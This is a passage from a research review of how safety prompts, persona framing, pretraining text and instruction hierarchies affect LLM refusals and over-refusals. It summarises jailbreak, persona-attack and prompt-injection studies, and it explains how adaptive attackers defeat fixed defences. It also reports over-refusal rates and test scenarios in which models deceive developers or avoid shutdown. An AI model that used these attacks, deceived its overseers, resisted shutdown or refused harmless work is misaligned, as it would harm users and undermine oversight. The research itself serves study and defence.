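Zheng and colleagues' counts allow the same calculation for Vicuna. Meta's prompt moved Vicuna's c from 0.46 to −0.39 but barely changed its d′, which went from 4.70 to 4.73. CodeLlama's d′ also barely changed, from 4.97 to 4.91. Vicuna and CodeLlama were the only two of the eight models that made both kinds of error with and without the prompt. Five of the others never refused a harmless query without the prompt, so their starting d′ can't be estimated reliably.

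Gupta and Tanwisuth's main analysis leaves out the condition with no system prompt, so it can't show whether adding a system prompt improves discrimination. The three proprietary models each answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt because of the cost. The judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, saw only the answers, and a human rater agreed with the final label on 72 of 105 answers.

The behavioural measure, d′, is also an imperfect measure of recognition. A clarifying question or a safe alternative counts as a failure to refuse, even when the model has recognised that the request is dangerous. Prompts that encourage such responses can therefore lower d′ without making the model worse at noticing harm.

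### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

A test that contains only harmful requests can't show whether a model refuses selectively or indiscriminately. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* with requests in a disguised text format. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful requests, but also 99% of the harmless ones. In plain text, it had refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. The researchers recommend reporting the "harm gap", the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Llama's gap fell from 82 points in plain text to zero in the disguised format. Qwen2.5-7B refused slightly fewer of the disguised harmful requests, at 91%, but kept a gap of 61 points.

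The harmless requests must also be difficult enough to reveal unnecessary refusals. *XSTest* (2023) uses safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, because models often react to particular words instead of the meaning. One configuration of Llama-2 called questions about how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack "not meaningful", while another answered them. *XSTest* found that system prompts could steer this behaviour, but not consistently enough to guarantee safety without exaggerated caution.

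Training data is part of the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock refusal sentence in safety-training answers from the reasons that follow it, and finds that the stock sentences encouraged models to rely on superficial cues. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the models less safe. The benefit carried over to examples placed in the context, so developers who write example refusals might do better to explain the danger than to repeat an apology.

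Over-refusal also remains a problem in recent models that read images. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), adding a safety prompt made models refuse more harmless requests, mostly when they had to answer a question about an image. With one of the two prompts tested, Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% of the harmless questions from one benchmark. Refusals changed little when the task was to locate something in the image, so how much a prompt increases over-refusal can depend on the form of the task as well as its content.

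Weng and colleagues compared several fixed reminders on eight models, using jailbreaks that had already succeeded and harmless requests that the models had already refused.

| Text added to the request | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Safety reminder | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Self-reminder | 41.0% | 83.6% |
| Reminder of both safety and helpfulness | 45.7% | 76.7% |
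| Two refusing demonstrations (In-Context Defense) | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| Helpfulness reminder | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Reminder chosen for each request | 35.2% | 55.7% |

Both figures in the first row are high because of how the researchers selected the requests, and almost any change to the input would probably lower them. Even the helpfulness reminder reduced successful jailbreaks by 28 points. Comparing the reminders with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with the first row. Among the five fixed texts, the more jailbreaks a text stopped, the more harmless requests the models still refused, as one would expect if the texts mainly changed the models' readiness to refuse.

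For the last row, the researchers read the recognition and refusal signals before the model began its answer and used them to choose a safety reminder, a helpfulness reminder, both or neither. The models refused fewer harmless requests with this method than with any fixed text, and only the plain safety reminder stopped more jailbreaks. So the models' activations contained information about which requests should be refused that a fixed reminder did not use. However, the models still refused more than half of these harmless requests, and the method requires access to the model's activations and labelled training examples.

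## Do associations learned in pre-training explain the assistant role's effect?

Mou and colleagues suggest that role prompts help against jailbreaks because models have learned to associate "AI Assistant" with "human values" during pre-training and fine-tuning, but they did not test this. Later studies support part of the explanation. Some models refuse harmful requests before any post-training, and changing how the pre-training text portrays AI changes the choices a model makes when told that it is an AI assistant. But post-training greatly strengthens refusal, and it could link refusal to the assistant role on its own. It is still unknown how much of a role prompt's protection comes from each stage.

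### From many characters to one assistant

The fullest argument for the pre-training explanation comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue roughly as follows:

1. To predict text well, a model has to predict what many real people and fictional characters would say. Pre-training therefore teaches it to imitate many characters.
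2. If the input looks like a conversation between a user and an assistant, the model continues with what such an assistant would probably say.
3. Post-training refines this assistant character by making some of its traits stronger and others weaker.
4. The character's traits then largely determine how the model answers.

For pre-training to explain a role prompt's effect, the model must also have learned to associate the words "safe and helpful AI assistant" with characters who refuse harmful requests, so that those words make it more likely to continue as such a character.

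An experiment that Marks and colleagues cite shows that a model can learn this kind of connection from descriptions alone. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Ordinary text less obviously connects AI with good behaviour. Marks and colleagues point out that many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are bad role models. In one test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. If pre-training supplies a protective association, it may come more from the word "assistant" than from "AI".

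Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. They also warn that evidence from inside models could make the account look better supported than it is, because researchers may find it easier to interpret representations that a model keeps from pre-training than those it acquires in post-training.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Jack Lindsey co-wrote both this paper and *The Persona Selection Model*, so the two are not fully independent.

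The researchers listed 275 roles, including consultants, ghosts and demons. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model checked whether each answer really expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the internal activations over the answers that did. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model with no role to play. The axis is the difference

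v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation over the roles that the model fully played).

This direction is close to the one along which the roles differ most. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are near the assistant's end, and ghosts, bards and hermits are near the other.

Lu and colleagues then tested 1,100 attacks that each assigned a persona likely to go along with a harmful question. The attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same kind of question without a persona led to harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Pushing the activations towards the assistant's end of the axis made harmful answers much less common, though the models seldom refused outright. When Llama had to play an eco-extremist and suggest ways to disrupt businesses, it normally proposed vandalism and cyberattacks, but with the push it proposed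 boycotts. The axis therefore seems to represent more than a readiness to refuse.

Constantly pushing a model in one direction can damage its other abilities, so the researchers also tried a limit that applies only when the model drifts too far from the assistant. If h is an activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest position allowed along it, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

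where ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the rule adds 3v and brings the position back to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the persona attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. About two-fifths of the harmful answers also remained.

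A separate experiment tested whether distance from the assistant predicts later harmful answers. In each conversation, the model first answered an unrelated question while playing one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful request. The further its activations were from the assistant's end during the first answer, the more often it answered the request harmfully. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest must depend on the role itself, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

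A model can also return to the assistant character without any safety instruction. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker who dealt in insider information, and it answered several unethical requests. After a series of practical questions, its activations had moved back to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. This may help explain why Dai and Patel found that harmless examples reduced harmful answers in two models. It also suggests that later messages can weaken the effect of a role prompt given at the start of a conversation. Across Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, the user's latest message strongly predicted the model's next position on the axis.

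These results come from post-trained models. To find out what the axis represents before post-training, Lu and colleagues took the axes from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied them to the base models. They had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". When pushed towards the assistant's end of the axis, the models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and traits such as friendliness. They less often described a religious or spiritual purpose.

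Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant character inherits mainly from helpful human characters and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI. This supports a modified version of Mou and colleagues' proposal, in which pre-training teaches the model about helpful professionals and post-training attaches the label "AI assistant" to them. The experiment did not test whether the base models refused anything. Lu and colleagues also found that roles vary along nearly the same directions in Gemma's base model as in its post-trained version. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they gave the base model answers that the post-trained model had written.

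The study also leaves open whether the axis explains the effect of safety prompts. Its system prompts either assigned a character or told the model to answer as itself, and none called it a safe assistant. Researchers could measure whether a safe-assistant prompt moves the model's activations towards the assistant end of the axis during an attack. They could then hold the position on the axis constant and see whether the prompt still helps.

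### Refusals before post-training

If pre-training teaches a model that assistants refuse harmful requests, a base model should sometimes refuse them when the input looks like a chat. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They presented each request as a user's message followed by the start of an assistant's reply, and counted the answers that opened with a typical refusal phrase.

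| Average refusal rate | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 48% | 3% |
| Their chat versions | 90% | 3% |

The base models were already selective, and post-training nearly doubled their refusals of harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the exact rates depend on small details of the prompt.

Arditi and colleagues had written that base models do not refuse harmful requests. The prompt format may explain the disagreement, because in their own tests of base models they put nothing before the request, so the model had no assistant's reply to continue. They also found that harmful requests produced activations similar to the chat model's refusal direction, and concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation. But that direction can partly reflect recognition of harm, so the similarity doesn't show that a base model is inclined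 to refuse.

A more mundane explanation for the refusals is that the base models were trained on chatbot transcripts. Developers trained Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 after ChatGPT's release, when its refusals were already spreading online. Commenters on Kissane and colleagues' post noted that Google had also filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pre-training data, and that the next generation of Qwen was trained partly on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Such pre-training already includes some of what people usually mean by post-training.

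LLaMA 1 is more informative because nearly all of its training text dates from before ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version, Vicuna. In some, it effectively said that it didn't understand or didn't know how to help. Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers, guessed that such replies are common on the internet. If so, the refusals may have little to do with human values. But the replies being common can't alone explain why the model used them far more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones. If the 3% refusal rate for harmless requests is a simple average over the three models, LLaMA 1 refused at most about 9% of them.

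The most direct test of a role prompt is in a comment under the post, where one of the researchers reports results for Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the input contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when he added Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a chat with an artificial intelligence assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The prompt does not tell the model to refuse, and Pythia had not gone through post-training, so something in the description must have triggered the refusals.

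This result is striking but needs a follow-up, because many of the refusals were claims of incompetence and the comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests with the same prompt. If Pythia also refused to explain how to bake bread, the prompt had made it generally unhelpful rather than triggering a learned link between assistants and values. Another commenter suggested that a base model would predict much less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". Swapping those two words in the same prompt would be an easy way to test whether the role matters.

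Kissane and colleagues compared how refusal works inside base and chat models. They added a refusal direction to each base model's activations, taken either from the base model itself or from its chat version. Both raised refusals of harmful requests to more than 88%. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, but not in LLaMA 1. The researchers conclude that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma and changed it more in LLaMA.

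*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds a larger change after post-training. A refusal direction taken from a base model had only a limited effect on the post-trained model, including in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. This is compatible with the other study's result, because that study mainly moved directions from chat models to base models, not from base models to chat models. A base model may respond to the chat model's refusal direction, and the chat model may have learned to rely on additional signals that the base model lacks. In that case, pre-training would provide only a starting point for refusal.

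### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

Another way to separate the effects of pre-training and post-training is to test how much a prompt can do without post-training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces URIAL, a fixed prompt that turns a base model into a rough chat assistant. It combines a system prompt, adapted from the one for Llama-2's chat models, with a few example conversations. ChatGPT scored the models' answers to 200 harmful or provocative requests from 1 to 5, where 5 was the safest.

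| Safety score | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with a simple question-and-answer format | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| Base model with plain examples, no system prompt | 1.97 | not reported |
| URIAL with one example | not reported | 4.88 |
| URIAL with three examples | 4.29 | 4.96 |
| URIAL with eight examples | 4.97 | not reported |
| Meta's post-trained chat model | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The 70-billion-parameter model came close to the chat model's score with a single example, a harmless question about renewable energy. The system prompt therefore most likely caused the improvement. The three-example version also includes an example in which the assistant refuses a request about torturing a friend who stole money, so its score can't isolate the system prompt's effect.

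URIAL doesn't isolate the role's effect either. Like Meta's safety prompt, its system prompt combines a role with rules against harmful content. It also lets the model reject controversial topics. A base model that has learned to follow written rules could score well without associating assistants with safety. The result does show that a safety prompt can work without post-training. Text from ChatGPT is unlikely to explain Llama-2's result, because the model's pre-training data ended in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. A high average score on plain requests doesn't show that the prompted model would resist jailbreaks.

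Lin and colleagues also compared base and chat models one token at a time. They had the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model write answers and checked how the base model ranked each token in them. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as greetings and transitions, but they also included words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

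They take this as support for the view that post-training is largely superficial. But counting tokens is misleading for refusal, because changing a few tokens can change the whole answer. The two models differed most at the beginning of an answer, which usually determines whether the model helps or declines. A base model given the opening of a refusal may finish it just as the chat model would, but it is much less likely to write that opening itself.

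### Changing what models read about AI

The experiments on existing base models can't show which texts produced their behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of different texts by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more used the ordinary text plus documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly (in one version) or well (in the other) in high-stakes situations.

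The researchers told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They wrote the added documents to match the scenarios drawn from articles, and kept the scenarios drawn from textbooks to test whether the effect would spread.

| Misaligned choices by base models | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
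|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that pre-training text affects what a model associates with the assistant role. The fall from 40% to 6% is particularly convincing, because the models had not been trained on any documents written for the textbook scenarios. Documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, raising misaligned choices by six percentage points on the article scenarios and not at all on the textbook ones.

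Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pre-training included text about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pre-training also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. When they added documents about misaligned AI only near the end of pre-training, some of the harm persisted.

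Filtering raises a similar problem, because a model that has never read about bad behaviour may also have learned little about rejecting it. Tice and colleagues cite a finding by Maini and others that some toxic text in pre-training can help a model represent harmful content and so become safer. In Tice and colleagues' own experiment, adding good examples worked far better than filtering. Many of those examples showed an AI considering a misaligned action and then deciding against it.

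The association can also form late in training. Adding aligned-AI documents only in a final billion tokens, where they made up half the text, reduced misaligned choices after post-training to 15.2%, close to the 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. A developer could therefore create much of the effect with a short extra stage of training, whether that stage is called pre-training or post-training.

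These tests did not measure refusal of harmful requests, and choosing the better of two written options is easier than resisting a jailbreak. The researchers also trained each version only once. The added documents dealt with risks such as deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse. An AI that accepts being shut down might still help a user commit fraud. The results show that pre-training can shape the assistant character, but they do not show that ordinary pre-training text has taught it to refuse.

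### How post-training could produce the same effect

Developers train chat models on many conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. These conversations use the same control tokens and have similar system prompts and refusals. A prompt that begins "You are a safe and helpful AI assistant" could make refusal more likely because it resembles the contexts in which the model learned to refuse. This explanation doesn't require the model to have learned an association between assistants and good values in pre-training.

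Models receive considerable direct training on refusal. Tice and colleagues used a public recipe with 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples. In the next stage, they used 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, including another 26,000 safety examples. Mou and colleagues note that Meta also trained Llama-2 on adversarial requests paired with safe answers.

Context distillation makes the connection between safety prompts and post-training especially direct. Let s be a safety prompt, x a harmful request and p₀ the model before this training. The developer first generates a safe answer y with the prompt in place, and then trains a new model p to give that answer without it:

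y is drawn from p₀(y | s, x), and training minimises −log p(y | x).

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes using this method with safety prompts that, among other things, called the model a responsible assistant. Anthropic had earlier used context distillation with a prompt of 14 example conversations, according to Lin and colleagues.

After such training, the chat format alone should produce much of the behaviour that once required the safety prompt. This fits Zheng and colleagues' tests, in which Llama-2 refused nearly every plain harmful request with or without a prompt. But context distillation removes the prompt from the training input, so it doesn't directly teach the model to respond to safety wording. That would require other training in which the prompt stays in the input. Context distillation also works only if the safety prompt already improves p₀'s answers, so while it can spread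 and strengthen an existing response to the prompt, it can't explain where that response first came from.

A model can play the assistant role without refusing harmful requests. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes models that developers train to comply with every request, for example to test dangerous capabilities. Ordinary chat models also vary widely in how often they refuse. In tests for *Refuse without Refusal*, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Post-training can therefore override the associations a model learned about assistants in pre-training, or fail to build on them.

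The post-training explanation also fits well with the two models in Hu and colleagues' tests that never refused, whatever the persona. If pre-training gave protective roles a strong meaning, we would expect them to have at least a small effect on those models, unless later training had overwritten that meaning.

Post-training can make a model avoid harm even when the assistant is not speaking. Marks and colleagues describe an unfinished user's message in which a coin toss decides between a harmless task and a harmful one. When asked to continue the message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The researchers also gave Claude, without any chat format, the beginning of a list of instructions for producing a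 biological weapon, and it always changed the subject.

Neither example fits the idea that the model avoids harm only because it is playing a careful assistant. Marks and colleagues consider whether post-training might add something like a content filter to a model that otherwise still imitates characters. Such a filter could protect against the worst requests under any role, while the assistant character could affect how the model handles less extreme ones.

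Post-training alone can't easily explain the evidence from Pythia and URIAL, because those models had none, but the evidence from Hu and colleagues' models is also hard to attribute only to pre-training. A more plausible explanation is that models learn roughly how assistants behave during pre-training, and post-training determines how strongly they act on this and which words trigger that behavior.

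### Experiments that could separate the two explanations

The explanations make different predictions if researchers vary one stage of training while holding the other constant.

| Experiment | Prediction if the link comes from pre-training | Prediction if it comes from post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Give a base model trained on text from before ChatGPT a role prompt with no safety rules | It refuses more harmful requests but hardly any more harmless ones | The role doesn't make it more selective |
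| Give identical post-training to models that read different descriptions of AI assistants | The role prompt protects some of them more than others | It protects them all about equally |
| Train a chat model to comply with everything, then add the role prompt | Some refusals return | Refusals don't return |
| Train a base model to refuse under an invented role name, then call it an AI assistant | "AI assistant" increases refusal more than an unfamiliar name does | Only the trained name has a special effect |
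| Describe the assistant in words that did not appear in post-training | The protection largely remains | The protection weakens |

The comparison of models with different pre-training would be the most informative. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run it without paying for pre-training. They would need to test each model with and without the role prompt. If S is the safe rate and A and B are two versions of the pre-training text, the quantity of interest is

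[S_A(role) − S_A(no role)] − [S_B(role) − S_B(no role)].

The two "no role" conditions are needed because, without them, a model that is safer under every prompt could be mistaken for one in which the role prompt works better. The test should also use jailbreaks, so that there are enough unsafe responses for the role prompt to reduce. Documents about AI assistants refusing to help with crimes would make a better comparison than the existing ones about shutdown and deception. Adding them only in the late stage of training, which takes less compute, may be enough.

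Some of the other results would be harder to interpret. Training a model to comply with everything may erase an association from pre-training, so a failure to restore refusals wouldn't prove that the association never existed. Results from unfamiliar wording would also be ambiguous, because a model learns in pre-training which words have similar meanings and could use this knowledge to apply a response learned in post-training to a new description of the same role. The base-model test avoids both problems. The Pythia comment already covers half of it, and the other half would add harmless requests and prompts that describe someone other than an assistant.

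## How well does this protection hold in deployed systems?

Tests with fixed attacks overstate how well a safety prompt protects a deployed system, because a real attacker can keep changing the attack until it works. Developers now train models to give system instructions priority over user text. Most recent models follow the system instruction in most direct conflicts, but they are less reliable when the conflicting instruction comes from a tool or when many instructions conflict. Deployed systems also have safeguards outside the prompt, so a developer has to test a prompt on the system that will use it.

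### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Mou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each tested every system prompt against the same attack templates. This kind of test estimates the average chance that an attack from a fixed set succeeds. But an attacker who can try many attacks and read the answers needs only one that works, so protection against them depends on the success rate of the best attack they can find. A system prompt can bring the average close to zero and leave that highest rate almost unchanged. For example, if the prompt warns the model about fictional stories, templates that use fiction will fail more often, but an attacker can stop using fiction.

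*AutoDojo* (2026) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks often failed against attackers who adapted to them. Both papers concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page. They cover several kinds of defence, so they don't give a failure rate for safety prompts alone.

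Fixed tests can also rank defences wrongly. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two ways of training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to resist attacks. The method that did better on fixed tests let through 57.4% of adaptive attacks, and the other let through 37.0%.

A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked effective.

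### Training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that many attacks work because models often give a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from users or third parties. They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the output of tools such as web search, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking using two kinds of examples.

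In the first kind, where the instructions agree, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the system message. In the second kind, where the instructions conflict, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. For example, if the system message asks for a translation into Spanish and the user's text contains an order to print something else, the model should translate the order.

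This training improved resistance to system prompt extraction by 63% and to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Stating the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well than training, though using both sometimes gave the best results. The trained model also wrongly ignored or refused more requests in two tests of harmless messages that resemble attacks.

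Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, another OpenAI paper, express the ranking as a rule about sets. Let B₀ be all possible answers and Cᵢ the answers that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer remains, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a password, and the user asks for the password and for a reply in French. No answer can fully satisfy both messages. Read literally, a rule that the system message overrides a conflicting user message would also discard the request for French. A useful model has to apply the rule to each instruction separately.

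OpenAI's own ranking has more levels. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the order in its Model Spec in September 2025 to root, system, developer, user and guideline. No message can override root rules. The changes OpenAI lists for its August 2026 update do not affect this order. A developer's safety prompt is therefore on the third level, where it can restrict what users get but can't loosen the rules above it, so a request for help with a bomb should fail whatever the developer wrote.

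The ranking describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that they do not fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and training can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

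Guo and colleagues tried to make the ranking more robust in GPT-5-Mini. They gave it simple rules that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, while a second model searched for messages that would make it break them. Some training tasks used requests that only looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the system message called "not confidential", and the model failed if it refused. Without these tasks, robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

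They then paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts, with bonuses for success.

| Model | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The trained model failed on 0.4% of individual attempts, but persistent attackers succeeded on more than a tenth of their tasks. These tasks involved simple rules such as banned words, so the figures are not jailbreak rates. Guo and colleagues report that, on a separate set of difficult safety conversations, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% in the original model to 0.7% in the trained model with a safety policy in its system prompt.

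Before the training, repeating the developer's instruction after the user's message made GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of ability. After the training, added defences, which included prompt text and a second model that checked or rewrote answers, brought smaller gains in robustness and larger losses of ability, and some made the model less robust. This may be one reason safety prompts do little for some of the strongest models.

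### Do current models follow the ranking?

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. In one set of conflicts, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids, and the models followed the system prompt an average of 84.6% of the time. In the other, a tool's output contains an instruction that the user never gave, and the models kept to the user's request an average of 69.6% of the time.

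They also varied how firmly the system prompt stated the rule. For conflicts with the user, the firmer version included an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. For conflicts with a tool, it included a detailed warning about prompt injection.

| Conflicts resolved correctly | User: plain rule | User: firmer rule | Tool: no warning | Tool: detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
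| Grok 4.20 | 96.4% | 96.1% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 60.9% | 85.4% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Mean of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

The wording of a system prompt therefore still matters for many 2025 and 2026 models, but its effect is hard to predict. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did about equally badly without a warning about tools. Adding the warning nearly solved the problem for Grok but barely helped Nova. Qwen's result improved greatly for conflicts with users but not at all for conflicts with tools.

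Adding more instructions can also lower scores. When the system prompt also prescribed the exact wording of the refusal, the average score for conflicts with users was 85.0%, lower than with the firmer rule alone. A model could fail this version by refusing in its own words, so the lower score doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

Models also followed some kinds of rules much more often than others. They kept to a permitted topic 97.1% of the time but obeyed a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time, which matters for agents. Nearly all the conflicts involved requests that are harmless in themselves, such as saying a forbidden word. The benchmark therefore measures whether models follow the ranking of instructions, and a model that scores well could still answer a harmful request that its system prompt doesn't mention.

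An agent may also receive instructions from many sources with different authority, such as company rules, project files and several members of a group chat. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled each instruction with a numbered rank and tested 13 models on 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 42.7% of the tasks correctly. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels of authority.

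As in *SafePyramid*, one mistake fails the whole task, so these scores understate how well the models follow individual instructions. To isolate the effect of ranking, the researchers held constant the number of instructions to follow and went from six ranks without conflicts to twelve ranks with up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy on these coding tasks still fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model.

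More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the main coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%. But for five of six models, small changes to the rank numbers changed the outcome on at least 8% of tasks, even though the order of the ranks stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues put all the conflicting instructions in the same message, so the study tests explicit rank labels and provides little evidence about whether models prioritize system prompts over user messages.

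### Mistaking the user's text for the model's own

A model can rank instructions by author only if it can identify who wrote each part of its input. An application can stop users from entering the control tokens that mark each message, but the model also infers authorship partly from the text itself. If a user's message contains a long dialogue between a person and an assistant, the model may treat the assistant's lines as its own earlier answers. Anil and colleagues found a sign of this in a model whose internal representations of imitation speaker labels came to resemble those of the real labels as the dialogue went on. This helps explain why many compliant examples can weaken refusal even when they are all in one user message.

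Role embeddings, an idea from Cem Anil, the lead author of that work, mark authorship on every token. For a token written by the assistant, let h be its activation, r a direction of length 1 that stands for "assistant" and u one that stands for "user". The software replaces h with

h − (h · r)r − (h · u)u + γ‖h‖r.

The two subtractions remove h's existing components along the two directions, and the last term adds a mark proportional to the length of h. If h has length 10 and γ is 0.5, the mark has length 5. For a user's token, r and u swap places in the formula. A user can imitate the assistant's style but can't choose the mark, because the software adds it according to who sent the message.

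In an early experiment, researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 with these marks and another without them. Both copies saw the same set of about 2,000 examples, including long fake dialogues followed by a proper answer. The researchers then measured how quickly a harmful continuation became more likely as the fake dialogue got longer. The likelihood rose more slowly in the copy trained with marks, especially when the researchers added them at nearly every layer instead of only at the input. This is promising because ordinary safety training had hardly changed that rate in Anil and colleagues' tests.

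The marks also made the model learn more slowly from examples of number sequences, a harmless task, so the method may weaken a useful ability. The researchers suspect that they introduced the marks too late, and propose using them from the start of post-training. They measured the probability of particular answers, not how often attacks succeed, so it is unclear how much protection role embeddings would give in deployed systems.

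Invented earlier replies also influence much newer models. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on real cybersecurity questions. Before each question, they added two invented replies in which the assistant either refused or accepted the same question. On 50 ambiguous questions, which could have a legitimate or malicious purpose, the models complied 75.3% of the time with no history, 57.8% after refusals and 81.0% after acceptances.

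The invented refusals had almost no effect on clearly harmless questions, where the models still complied in 397 of 400 cases. In a smaller test, models complied 67.5% of the time after accepting an unrelated request, compared with 41.9% after refusals. A developer who adds refusing examples to a prompt can therefore expect the largest change on borderline requests, where some of the extra refusals will be mistakes.

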